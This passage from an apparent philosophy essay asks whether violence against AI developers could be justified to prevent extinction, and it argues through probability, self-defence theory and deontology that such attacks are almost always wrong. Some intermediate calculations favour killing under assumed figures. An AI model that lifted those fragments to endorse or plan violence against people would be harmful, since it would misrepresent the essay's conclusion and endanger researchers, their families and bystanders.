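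The evolutionary theory is speculative, and neither essay offers data. It also fits a politician seizing power better than a lone attacker who expects to go to prison, although the attacker may gain other things, such as revenge or an end to feeling helpless. But the practical advice depends only on the much safer claim that people who talk themselves into murder are usually mistaken. Yudkowsky himself doesn't say that such a rule could never have an exception.

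### How often the verdict would be right

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much weight the person's own conclusion deserves. Suppose that private violence would avert a catastrophe in one of every 10,000 situations in which somebody seriously considers it. Suppose also that this person recognises a true case 90% of the time and wrongly sees one in only 1% of the others. These numbers are invented, and the second pair is generous to anyone who is frightened. Over a million situations, they give:

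| | Person decides violence is needed | Person decides it isn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence would avert catastrophe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Violence would not | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The person decides that violence is needed 10,089 times and is right 90 times, or about 0.9% of the time. Their judgement raises the probability that violence is needed ninetyfold from 0.01%, but true cases are so rare that false alarms still vastly outnumber them. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease, which is why they order another test before they operate.

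Nobody has counted how often violence would avert a catastrophe, so a critic can reject the figure of one in 10,000. But even if the true figure were one in 100, the person would still be wrong slightly more often than right.

Mistaken attacks can cause a backlash that raises the risk of extinction, so someone committed to expected value can't assume that a 0.9% chance of being right is enough when everyone's life is at stake. It might be enough if mistaken attacks harmed only their victims. But there are 111 mistaken verdicts for each correct one. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that a successful attack lowers the probability of extinction by one percentage point and that each mistaken attack has a 20% chance of raising it by 0.1 points. The mistakes then add about 2.2 points of expected risk for every point that the correct verdict removes. A defender can assume a larger benefit,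 but situations in which one attack would remove ten points of risk must be much rarer than those in which it would remove one.

Other people's judgement could greatly improve these odds. If a second person, equally reliable and with independent errors, also decided that violence was needed, the probability that both were right would rise to 45%. A third would bring it to about 99%. But doing the sum again in the same frightened state isn't an independent check, and asking a friend who has read the same posts adds little independence. If the second person disagreed, the probability that violence was needed would fall to 0.09%. Yudkowsky and Soares are as afraid of superintelligence as almost anyone, and both have publicly rejected violence.

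### Many people, one mistake

So far we have considered only one person's calculation, but many people are frightened of AI. When many people could each take the same action alone, the one who does tends to be the one who most overestimates its value. This is called the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. The rabbits went on to devastate large areas of farmland.

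If each of N people has a chance e of wrongly deciding to act, and their errors are independent, then:

chance that at least one acts = 1 − (1 − e)^N

With 1,000 people and a 0.1% chance each, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. With 10,000 people it is almost 100%.

This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, everyone wants what is best for all and is as likely to underestimate the value of acting as to overestimate it. But the people who guess too low do nothing, so their errors don't offset the error of whoever guesses highest. Similarly, the winner of an auction has often overpaid because the highest bid came from the person who most overestimated the item's value.

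People who fear AI read many of the same things, so their errors aren't independent. This makes it more likely that nobody acts, but if one person wrongly concludes that violence is justified, others may do so at the same time.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to correct for the curse. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although someone planning a crime can hardly do that. A person who can't consult the others can imagine that all of them have judged the act harmful, since their own decision makes the difference only in that case, and then ask whether it still looks worthwhile. In one version of the model, in which the typical error is one unit, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead if they estimate the act's value above zero. If four people could act, each should do so only if their estimate is above one unit, and that threshold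 keeps rising as the number of people grows.

Few people can do that calculation properly, so the remaining remedy is to leave the decision to the group. People can obey existing laws, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go and accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Someone who follows this rule can believe that p is 95% and say so everywhere, while accepting that they may not decide alone who should die for it. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the act would affect, which for an attack on AI researchers would include the researchers.

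Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, admitted that he didn't like its conclusion. In a mailing-list message titled *Unilateralist*, he wrote that he would intuitively rather strike out "gloriously" on his own than defer to a consensus.

Plenty of history supports that intuition. The LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by defying those around them, including Oskar Schindler, who protected Jews from the Nazis, Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 warning of American missiles to be false. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might have made the past worse. But people may remember the successes better than the failures. The people Schindler and Tubman rescued would also have voted for the rescue, and Petrov used his own judgement to avoid setting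 off violence. One commenter's advice on the post, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," is a good compromise.

### The danger of maximising one thing

Someone could get every fact right and still pursue the wrong goal. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, warned of this in September 2022 in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can. Karnofsky argues that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is "a terrible idea unless you're really sure" that it is the right thing. Nobody is sure what the right thing is in this case. Some effective altruists think that the more people live in the far future the better, while others believe something close to the opposite, and the two groups would be enemies if they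 pursued their goals without restraint.

The only aim in the case for violence is to maximise the number of lives saved. In that calculation, trust between people, keeping one's word and living without fear of attack matter only if they help save more lives.

Karnofsky thought that most effective altruists avoided the worst results because they were reasonable people with mixed values, and he doubted that their theory would have been enough on its own. Two months after his post, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, of fraud. A commenter on the post had objected that the pressure towards moderation is stronger than Karnofsky suggested, because people want to be liked and to live normal lives. That is probably true of most people in the movement, but it is much less true of somebody who has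 cut themselves off from friends and ordinary routines.

### Killing to prevent a catastrophe

During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs sank the Hydro, a civilian ferry carrying heavy water that Germany wanted for nuclear research. Eighteen people died. A watchman had found the saboteurs on board but let them stay when they said they were hiding from the Gestapo. Their leader, Knut Haukelid, thought about warning him, decided it might endanger the mission, and shook his hand instead.

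Yudkowsky tells this story in *Ethical Injunctions*. He thinks Germany very probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he can't bring himself to condemn the sinking. Unlike a private attacker, Haukelid was acting for the Allies in a war against a state that was murdering millions, and his superiors had approved the operation. Even with those checks, the danger was much smaller than the people who gave the order feared.

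The same fear affected Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. He kept quiet until war broke out, then told colleagues because he thought Germany might be working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with starting Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed more than 100,000 people.

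People can also use a coming catastrophe to excuse killings that couldn't prevent it. In 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader had predicted an apocalyptic war, killed 13 people in an attack on the Tokyo subway. The attackers included a doctor and physics graduates, so a scientific education doesn't protect people from this kind of error.

These examples show that intelligent people can be wrong about a catastrophe while feeling sure enough to kill. It doesn't follow that fears of catastrophe are usually wrong, since many people have also ignored real dangers.

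### Do the same doubts apply to everyone else?

Someone tempted by violence may object that if people can't rely on their own judgement, neither can those who do nothing, or the executives building a technology that they say might kill everyone.

The reply is right about the executives. They stand to gain money, power and a place in history, so Yudkowsky's theory of corrupted hardware fits them better than it fits most attackers. The unilateralist's curse also applies to them. If five companies could build superintelligence and four judged it too dangerous, the most optimistic one would still build it. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, criticised the conduct of both in the resignation posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). This is a strong reason for governments to take the decision away from the companies, but it doesn't justify handing the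 decision to an attacker, because the executives' poor judgement doesn't make the attacker's any better.

Inaction is also a choice, and it can be disastrous. Grace points out that governments are guessing about the future whether they rush a technology or regulate it, so nobody can avoid relying on uncertain estimates. But a person who rejects violence can still act. The mathematician Tim Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety although he didn't know how worried he should be. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) presents the institute's case as an expected-value calculation: if mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they save more than eight million expected lives. People use the same multiplication to argue for violence, and their estimates are just as uncertain. But if the mathematicians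 are wrong, they have probably wasted some time, and they can stop.

Reversibility favours lawful action over violence, because a legislature can repeal a bad law but an attacker can't undo a death. It doesn't favour the AI companies, because extinction is irreversible too. The argument from reversibility is also limited, because someone who waits for better evidence might wait until it is too late.

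The attacker and the companies differ more clearly in how much outside scrutiny they face. Employees, journalists, courts and governments can see at least some of what a company does and can sometimes stop it. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. These checks may be far too weak, but voters and legislators can strengthen them. An attacker has to avoid all these checks, because anyone who learned of the plan in time would try to prevent it.

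People who want to slow AI also have other options. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would be far less than a treaty, but a 50% chance of one is hard to reconcile with the claim that every peaceful route has closed.

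Those routes could close, and then this part of the answer would be weaker. But the person deciding that nothing else was left would be the one who wanted to attack, and Yudkowsky has observed that people rarely look "twice and then a third time for alternatives" before they break their own rules.

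## When may one person harm another to prevent a catastrophe?

An attack could still be wrong even if a correct expected-value calculation favoured it, counting the backlash and using estimates that well-informed people had checked. Most people believe that nobody may do certain things to another person, even when the overall result would be better. Philosophers disagree about how far that belief extends when the alternative is a catastrophe.

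### The surgeon and the five patients

A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs and one healthy patient whose organs would save all five. Nobody will find out, and the killing will have no other effects. Killing the healthy patient would save more lives than it takes, yet hardly anyone thinks the surgeon may do it. Philosophers call this case Transplant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes condemnation as the universal reaction to it.

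The usual explanation is that a moral constraint forbids killing the patient. A moral constraint is a rule against treating people in a certain way even when doing so would bring better results. Robert Nozick gave the idea its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought that someone who would commit one murder to prevent two, because they want as few murders as possible, misunderstands what rights are. A person who accepts a constraint against murder doesn't murder anyone, however many murders other people are planning.

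Critics find this paradoxical, because if murder is so terrible, it seems strange to forbid a murder that would prevent two others. A common reply is that the victims are separate people, so saving the five does not compensate the healthy patient for being killed. But if harms to different people could never be added together, five deaths would be no worse than one, which is hard to believe. Nobody has a fully satisfactory theory of why constraints hold, but the judgement that the surgeon must not kill the patient is about as secure as any in ethics.

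Most people accept some acts that kill one person to save five. They think, for example, that a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto a siding where it will kill one. One influential explanation for the difference is that the surgeon needs the patient's body to save the five, whereas the bystander would save the workers even if the siding were empty. On this view, the basic wrong is using someone as a means without their consent.

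An attack on an AI researcher would usually be closer to Transplant. Removing one person hardly slows AI, so the attacker usually hopes to frighten other researchers or shock the public. Such a plan uses the victim's suffering as a means. That is very hard to justify if the victim is innocent, so it matters a great deal whether an AI developer is innocent in the relevant sense.

### Rules for people who care only about results

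Philosophers who judge acts only by their consequences were defending firm rules long before Yudkowsky's essays. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill compared moral rules to the almanac that sailors take to sea already calculated. He argued that people inherit a long record of which acts tend to do harm, so they don't need to work out afresh whether murder is harmful.

R. M. Hare developed this into a two-level theory in *Moral Thinking* (1981). When people are calm and well informed, they can think critically about which rules would have the best results. In ordinary life, and above all under pressure, they should follow those rules, because haste and self-interest make new calculations unreliable. Hare imagined an archangel who could safely calculate every time because it had unlimited knowledge and no bias. A frightened person working alone has limited knowledge and is especially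 prone to bias, and so has strong reason to follow the rules.

In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker argues that an act is wrong if it breaks the moral code that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone accepted it. His code tells people to prevent disasters even when that means breaking a promise or some other rule. A code that also let people kill anyone they suspected of causing a disaster would almost certainly have worse results than one that left such decisions to courts and governments, so the duty to prevent disasters supports violence less than it may seem to. People who believe that vaccines or abortion clinics cause mass death would have the same permission to kill, and everybody would have to fear what others believed.

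An old objection to these theories is that a person who cares only about results seems to have no reason to keep a rule when breaking it would have better results. If they may break it whenever that is so, the rule adds nothing to the aim of getting the best results. Hare can reply, as Yudkowsky does, that people are bad at recognising the exceptions. That is a good practical answer, but it doesn't explain why the patient has a personal complaint against the surgeon, who has wronged the patient and not merely followed an unreliable policy.

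### What if enough lives are at stake?

Philosophers who accept constraints disagree about whether they are absolute. Traditional Catholic teaching forbids ever intentionally killing an innocent person, while others allow breaking a constraint, especially when that is the only way to avoid a catastrophe, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2011). Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying that justice should be done even if the world perishes. For someone worried about human extinction, the choice is literally between justice and the world's survival, and many people can't believe it would be right to let everyone die rather than kill one person.

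Threshold deontology is the view that moral constraints hold until the harm at stake passes some very high level. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2020) describes the legal philosopher Michael Moore's version, in which nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but doing so is permissible, and perhaps even required, if enough people are in danger. If the threshold were 1,000 lives, human extinction would pass it more than eight million times over. So telling a person who fears extinction only that killing is wrong doesn't answer them.

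However, the threshold applies to the harm that breaking the constraint would prevent. In the standard example, torturing one person reveals where a nuclear bomb is hidden and saves a city. An attack on AI research would at best slightly reduce the probability of catastrophe, and threshold deontologists don't agree on how to deal with probabilities. If the threshold is measured in expected lives saved, the earlier imaginary attack passes a threshold of 1,000 when it has no chance of backlash, because it saves 83,000. With a 20% chance of backlash, it would be expected to cause more deaths than it prevents, so it has no net benefit that could justify breaking the constraint. If the threshold instead requires a high probability that the act will prevent the catastrophe, no attack on one person or company comes close to meeting it.

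Larry Alexander's best-known criticism is that any threshold is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why it should be 1,000 lives and not 900 or 2,000. A threshold also leads to strange results. If it is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger, killing an innocent person to save them is forbidden, but if somebody pulls one more person into danger, the killing becomes permissible and all 1,000 survive. Someone estimating the danger from AI can do something similar by raising the estimate until it passes the threshold.

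Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, replies that whether thresholds are ad hoc depends on a more basic issue about deontology. The lack of an exact number may not be fatal, since no exact number of hairs separates people who are bald from people who aren't. But vagueness doesn't solve the problem of the 999 people. Threshold deontology is still probably the most plausible position for someone who thinks both that the surgeon must not kill and that the world must not perish, and it leaves open whether harming an innocent person could be permissible in an extreme case.

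### Is an AI developer an attacker?

A person may kill a murderer who is trying to kill them, even though this saves only one life and takes another. The case for self-defence therefore doesn't depend on saving many lives, and one reader of Yudkowsky's essay appealed to it for that reason. The murderer is liable to defensive harm, which means that, because of his own conduct, force used to stop the threat doesn't wrong him. If AI developers are also liable, the comparison with the surgeon's patient fails.

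The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) sets out several theories of what makes a person liable to force. Kimberly Ferzan thinks only people who are to blame for a threat are liable. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought blame doesn't matter. In her view, a man trapped at the bottom of a well may kill an innocent person blown in by the wind if that person would otherwise crush him.

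Jeff McMahan takes a position between these. He imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and is about to kill a pedestrian. The driver isn't to blame, but she knew that driving carries some risk and chose to drive, so McMahan thinks it is fairer for her to die than for the pedestrian to die. Michael Otsuka holds that people are responsible in this way if they are of sound mind, in control of their actions and aware that what they are doing is dangerous.

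Some AI developers seem to meet all three of Otsuka's conditions. They say publicly that AI has at least a 10% chance of killing everyone, and they keep working on it. That risk is far higher than any careful driver accepts. If their work does lead to extinction, many of them would probably be liable under McMahan's theory, and possibly under Ferzan's too. A reply to the argument for violence should acknowledge that these people bear some responsibility for what they build.

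But McMahan's driver is liable only because her car is in fact about to kill someone. If she takes the same risk and gets home safely, she is not liable to any harm. If p is 10%, an attacker who kills the developer has a 90% chance of killing someone whose work would not have caused extinction.

In another of McMahan's examples, a homeowner hears on the news that a murderer has escaped. The murderer's innocent twin, whose car has broken down, rings the doorbell, and the homeowner takes aim, thinking the twin is the murderer. Her mistake is reasonable, but on McMahan's theory she is liable to defensive force, and someone else may shoot her to save the twin. A person who attacks a developer because of a mistaken forecast would be in the homeowner's position, but with less excuse, because they face no apparent immediate threat.

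A defender could answer that people may use force against mere risks. If someone aims a ten-chamber revolver with one bullet at a stranger, a passer-by may knock the gunman down before he pulls the trigger, even though the stranger would probably survive. That is right, so uncertainty about AI doesn't settle the question of liability. But the passer-by ends the danger at once by stopping one person, and has no slower, gentler way to do it.

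Developers also differ in what they believe. Some AI researchers put the chance of extinction near zero, and others work at AI companies because they think the technology will be more dangerous without them. In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) calls people "minimally responsible" if they justifiably but mistakenly believe that a risky activity will do no wrongful harm. Such people bear some responsibility but are not culpable, so Ferzan's theory would exempt them.

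Jonathan Quong argues instead that people become liable by treating others as if they lacked rights. His theory might exempt someone who helps build AI as the lesser evil, since that person accepts that everyone has a right not to be killed. David Clark objected in 2026 that the theory exempts too many people, because people can also become liable through a mistake about whether they are endangering anyone. The dispute bears directly on safety researchers at AI companies.

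Most theories also say that liability comes from threatening someone's rights, and it is hard to see how people who will never be born could have rights that a developer violates. If they can't, the 10¹⁶ future lives don't increase anyone's liability. Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich argued in 2025 that a person can be liable for acting wrongly even if the act violates nobody's rights. If so, the loss of future generations might count, but the threat to 8.3 billion living people is already serious enough for a claim of self-defence.

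### Many small contributions

Thousands of people contribute to AI, and each could say their part is too small to matter. An imaginary case called Bathtub suggests this excuse is weak. A villain holds a victim down in a bath while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water for $20, and 100 litres are enough to drown the victim. No single helper makes a difference, yet it seems permissible for the victim to kill one of them if that is necessary to escape.

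The condition about escape is the relevant one for AI. If one helper dies and the others carry on, 109 litres still go into the bath and the victim drowns. Eleven helpers would have to stop for the victim to survive.

A defender might prefer Firing Squad, in which five riflemen are about to execute a prisoner unjustly. Only one has real bullets, nobody knows which, and killing any of them will scare the others away. Most people think the prisoner may shoot one of them, even if that man turns out to have had no real bullets. This case is the best model for an attack intended to frighten people out of AI research, and it shows that using one wrongdoer to scare the rest is not always wrong.

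However, the riflemen are all trying to kill the prisoner, while AI researchers aren't trying to kill anyone. The surviving riflemen also run away by stipulation, and there is no good reason to think that enough researchers would leave the field after an attack. McMahan also suggests that a person may be liable to more harm when the harm stops a threat they pose than when it uses them as a means. If so, even a developer who is responsible for a threat would have some moral protection against an attack meant to intimidate colleagues.

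### Does the threat have to be imminent?

Many legal systems allow defensive force only against an attack that is happening or about to happen. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence that is about to kill everyone, so violence against people trying to build one fails that test.

A defender of violence could reply that by the time the threat from a superintelligence is visible, it may be too late to stop it. Many philosophers would agree that a hostage whose captor plans to kill her on Friday may hit him on Wednesday if that is her only chance to escape. Some think imminence matters only as a sign of necessity, because people facing an imminent attack usually have no time to do anything but use force.

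Requiring imminence also helps other people verify a threat, and the hostage case doesn't change that. A witness can see a man raising a knife, and a jury can later ask whether the danger was real, but a forecast about superintelligence depends on a theory that experts dispute. The hostage also knows who intends to kill her, whereas some of the people an attacker blames for a future disaster may decide to stop. Before any superintelligence exists, many legislators, executives and engineers will make decisions that could prevent the disaster.

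### Is violence necessary?

Defensive force is necessary only if no less harmful option would be adequate. Suppose a victim could either kill an attacker, with a 90% chance of surviving, or break the attacker's arm, with a 10% chance of surviving. Killing counts as necessary, because breaking the arm would probably fail. If breaking the arm offered a 70% chance, killing might no longer be justified. A less harmful option can therefore rule out a more harmful one without being certain to work, but its chance of success has to be reasonably good by comparison.

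The argument that violence is necessary starts from how slowly politics moves compared with AI. A warning from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, gives it some support. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. A reader may conclude that there is no time to wait for the political process.

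But the warning came from a government that was using it to press for lawful action. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister’s Office announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It has four proposed guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
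- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The US Congress also has several serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) described three: a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override such laws,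 but would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September goes further. It would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). People in industry and government have also called for a pause on the most advanced development, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House task force has also given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

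There are good reasons to doubt that lawful routes will be enough. The compact is only a proposal, and most bills never become law. Blocking the release of a model might not stop a company from building it. An American law can't bind China, so a lasting halt would also need the two governments to negotiate an agreement. But a person who argues that violence is necessary also has to show that it would work better than these routes.

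Under the earlier invented figures, the attack lowered the probability of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, ignoring backlash. Suppose a licensing law would lower it by one percentage point. A campaigner who made the law 0.1 percentage points more likely to pass would then achieve as much as the attack without hurting anyone. One letter won't make the law that much more likely to pass, but years of skilled organising might.

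To judge whether harming someone is necessary, philosophers used to compare only different ways of stopping the same threat, but some now think the comparison should be wider. Suppose a person has time to save either Alice, by killing her attacker, or Vicky, by making a loud noise that scares Vicky's attacker away. Killing is the only way to save Alice, but the person could save a life without killing by helping Vicky instead. If these philosophers are right, someone considering violence against AI research has to consider every harmless way of doing as much good, including safety research and perhaps causes that have nothing to do with AI.

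People can also be responsible for having no gentler option left. If a victim destroys his own stun gun and then has to kill an attacker, it seems wrong for him to plead necessity. Jonas Haeg argued in 2025 that such earlier choices matter only when the person who poses the threat isn't culpable, and many AI developers may not be. On that view, someone who has ignored every lawful route for years has a weaker claim that there is no time left to try one. An attack that discredits peaceful campaigners also takes gentler options away from everyone else.

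### Proportionality and the chance of success

Force can be necessary to prevent a harm and still be disproportionate to it. A woman who can avoid a slap only by killing the person about to slap her has to put up with the slap. But if killing one liable person would really save humanity from extinction, almost nobody would call the killing disproportionate.

Developers don't get much protection from their numbers either. Frances Kamm argues that a defender should compare the harm to each wrongdoer separately with the wrong to be avoided. On her view, if killing any one of 1,000 murderers to save a victim would be proportionate, killing all of them to save that victim would be too. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, especially when the attackers aren't fully to blame, and some have suggested that each death leaves some injustice, which adds up until the total is too great. Someone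 who accepts Kamm's reasoning could use it to justify killing a very large number of AI researchers, provided that each was liable.

Proportionality weighs the harm against the good that the force achieves. Killing one replaceable researcher would achieve at most a short delay, and perhaps nothing, rather than the survival of humanity. A killing that achieves nothing is disproportionate however great the threat.

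The same fact raises doubts about whether such an attack would be defence at all. The philosopher Helen Frowe describes a view on which defensive force must be a way of averting a threat, though not necessarily the least harmful way. If someone has secretly given a victim a lethal dose of poison with no antidote, killing the poisoner can't save the victim, so on this view it isn't defence. It might be revenge or punishment, but Quong separates punishment from defensive harm, in which he gives no role to what people deserve. An attacker who thinks that an executive deserves to suffer is therefore making a different argument, which doesn't depend on preventing extinction.

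The best counterexample is a Western-style story in which killers have surrounded a man called Wayne, who has enough bullets to shoot one or two of them before the rest kill him. Shooting won't save him, yet many people think he is permitted to do it. Daniel Statman's explanation is that Wayne can still defend his honour, though not his life, while Edmund Flanigan calls such resistance a fitting protest. These ideas may be closest to what people mean when they say humanity should at least go down fighting.

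However, Wayne knows that the men outside are trying to murder him, and his last stand makes nobody else's death more likely. A person who attacks AI researchers may be wrong about the danger, and even if they are right, the backlash could reduce everyone else's chance of survival. Wayne's honour would not give him the right to put other people at that risk.

### Staff, families and bystanders

The argument for liability is strongest for executives who think AI might kill everyone and decide to build it anyway. It is much weaker for most other people an attack might hurt.

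Indirect contributors can sometimes be liable. If one woman makes arrows and another poisons them for an archer whom both know to be a murderer, neither seems innocent, even though somebody else shoots. Saba Bazargan argues that even a bank robbers' lookout who falls asleep may be liable when his companions threaten a witness, because he joined their plan. A defender of violence could say the same of anyone who joins an AI company. But the lookout meant to take part in a robbery, whereas an accountant or a cook at an AI company has joined no plan to hurt anyone, and a safety researcher may be making extinction less likely.

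If any contribution to AI were enough to make a person liable to attack, customers whose subscriptions help pay for it would be liable too. Many of the people an attacker wanted to save would then be legitimate targets, which suggests that this standard is far too low. McMahan and Cécile Fabre think that most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to be killed, and the same seems true of most people who work for an AI company or buy from it.

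Guards are in a different position because they stand in an attacker's way without building anything. Thomson's theory allows force against some completely innocent people who pose a threat, but she thought it wrong to harm an innocent person who merely blocks an escape route. A guard who stops an unjust attack also exercises the right to defend others.

An executive's partner or child is not a legitimate target under any theory of liability. They have contributed nothing to the supposed threat, and being related to the executive is not something they did. Hurting them to influence the executive would use them as a means, much as the surgeon would use the healthy patient.

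Neighbours, passers-by and firefighters aren't liable either. Defensive force that would harm people like them must pass a test McMahan calls "wide proportionality". The good achieved has to be much greater than the harm, because they keep their full right not to be hurt. Killing one bystander to save five people for certain might pass the test, but an attack that would probably achieve nothing fails it even if the risk of killing a bystander is small.

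### Who may decide for everyone?

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer considered Britain's decision to bomb German cities early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had few ways of striking back. He thought that this "supreme emergency" might have justified deliberately attacking civilians. For Walzer, the danger in such an emergency must be close and of an exceptionally terrible kind. He still condemned most of the bombing, because it took place after the emergency had passed.

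Extinction is terrible enough, but Walzer gave this permission to leaders acting for a political community and denied it to private people. Somebody fighting for their own life may attack only their attacker, however desperate the situation. He also thought leaders who use the permission are still guilty of a serious wrong.

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objects that this permission favours states without good reason. If a government may kill innocent people to save a community, it is hard to see why a stateless group facing the same fate may not. Coady would rather withdraw the permission from states than extend it to everybody else, though a defender of private violence could welcome his objection. British leaders kept bombing cities long after the danger that might have excused it had passed, which is a reason to worry about how people use such a permission once they have it.

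Theories of just war traditionally allow only a legitimate authority to decide to fight. Some people who fear AI ask what they should do if companies have captured the government and there is no legal remedy. They can fairly point out that the established ruler isn't the only source of authority, since Parliament fought Charles I because he was breaking the rules that were supposed to bind him. But many people recognised Parliament, and it could negotiate and order its soldiers to stop. A lone attacker represents nobody, so an AI company that wanted to give in would have no one to make terms with.

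Fabre thinks a third party may use defensive force only if the victim's right to use it has passed to them. Most people have given no such permission to anyone who attacks AI researchers and claims to be defending humanity. Other philosophers think it is enough that the victims don't refuse help. If a violent father is beating his five adult children and four of them refuse help, a neighbour may still rescue the fifth.

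Jonathan Parry accepts that rescue but argues that the neighbour shouldn't count the benefit to anyone who refuses help. If a rescue would harm a bystander, the number of people who accept help then matters, because saving one person may not justify a harm that saving five would. With 8.3 billion lives at stake, Parry's rule wouldn't forbid an effective attack even if only 1% of humanity accepted help, since that is 83 million people. Fabre's stricter rule would forbid it, so the objection from consent depends on a dispute that philosophers haven't settled.

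### Acting without knowing which theory is right

A reasonable person may be unsure which of these theories to believe. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Will MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend treating this much like uncertainty about facts. A person considers how good or bad an act is under each theory, then weights each verdict by their confidence in that theory.

When backlash makes an attack harmful overall, it hardly matters how much weight each moral theory gets. The attack is wrong under a theory that counts only consequences, because more people die as a result, and also under a theory with constraints, because it is murder.

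Moral uncertainty is harder to handle if the expected-value calculation favours the attack. Suppose someone is 80% confident that only consequences matter and 20% confident in a constraint that makes murder as bad as 1,000 deaths. If the attack would save 83,000 expected lives, the case for it has a weight of 0.8 × 83,000 = 66,400 lives, and the case against it has a weight of only 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. By this method, even someone 98% confident in the constraint would favour killing. This is the problem of fanaticism again, except that the small probability is now the probability that a moral theory is true. The figure of 1,000 is also questionable, because many people who believe in constraints deny that the wrongness of murder can be measured in lives saved.

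Bostrom and Ord have suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain, so those who care most about extinction can't win every vote by claiming that the stakes are enormous. These delegates would want the person to work hard on reducing the risk, while the delegates who believe in constraints would insist above all on not killing anyone. The obvious bargain is to reduce the risk by peaceful means, and the first group gives up very little by accepting it if peaceful work does about as much good as an attack. This gives even someone who strongly favours consequentialism a reason to respect the constraint against killing.

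### Which objections depend on the facts

Imagine a man alone in a room who is about to switch on a machine that he knows will kill everyone within the hour. Nobody else can build another, the police can't arrive in time, and hitting him would certainly stop him. Almost everyone except strict pacifists would think it right to hit him, and to kill him if nothing less would work.

AI development is nothing like this, but mostly because of facts that could change. Companies can replace the people they lose, governments still have time to act, experts disagree about the danger, and an attack would probably make matters worse. The objections from imminence, necessity, proportionality and the chance of success depend on these facts. The consequentialist case for firm rules also depends on facts, but on more stable ones about how badly people judge when they are frightened.

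Other objections don't depend on any forecast about AI. An executive's child or a passer-by isn't liable to be harmed, whether p is 1% or 99%. Using innocent people to frighten others wrongs those innocent people even when it works. An absolutist would say nothing could make it permissible, while a threshold deontologist would say only averting an immense catastrophe could.

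## State enforcement, civil disobedience and sabotage

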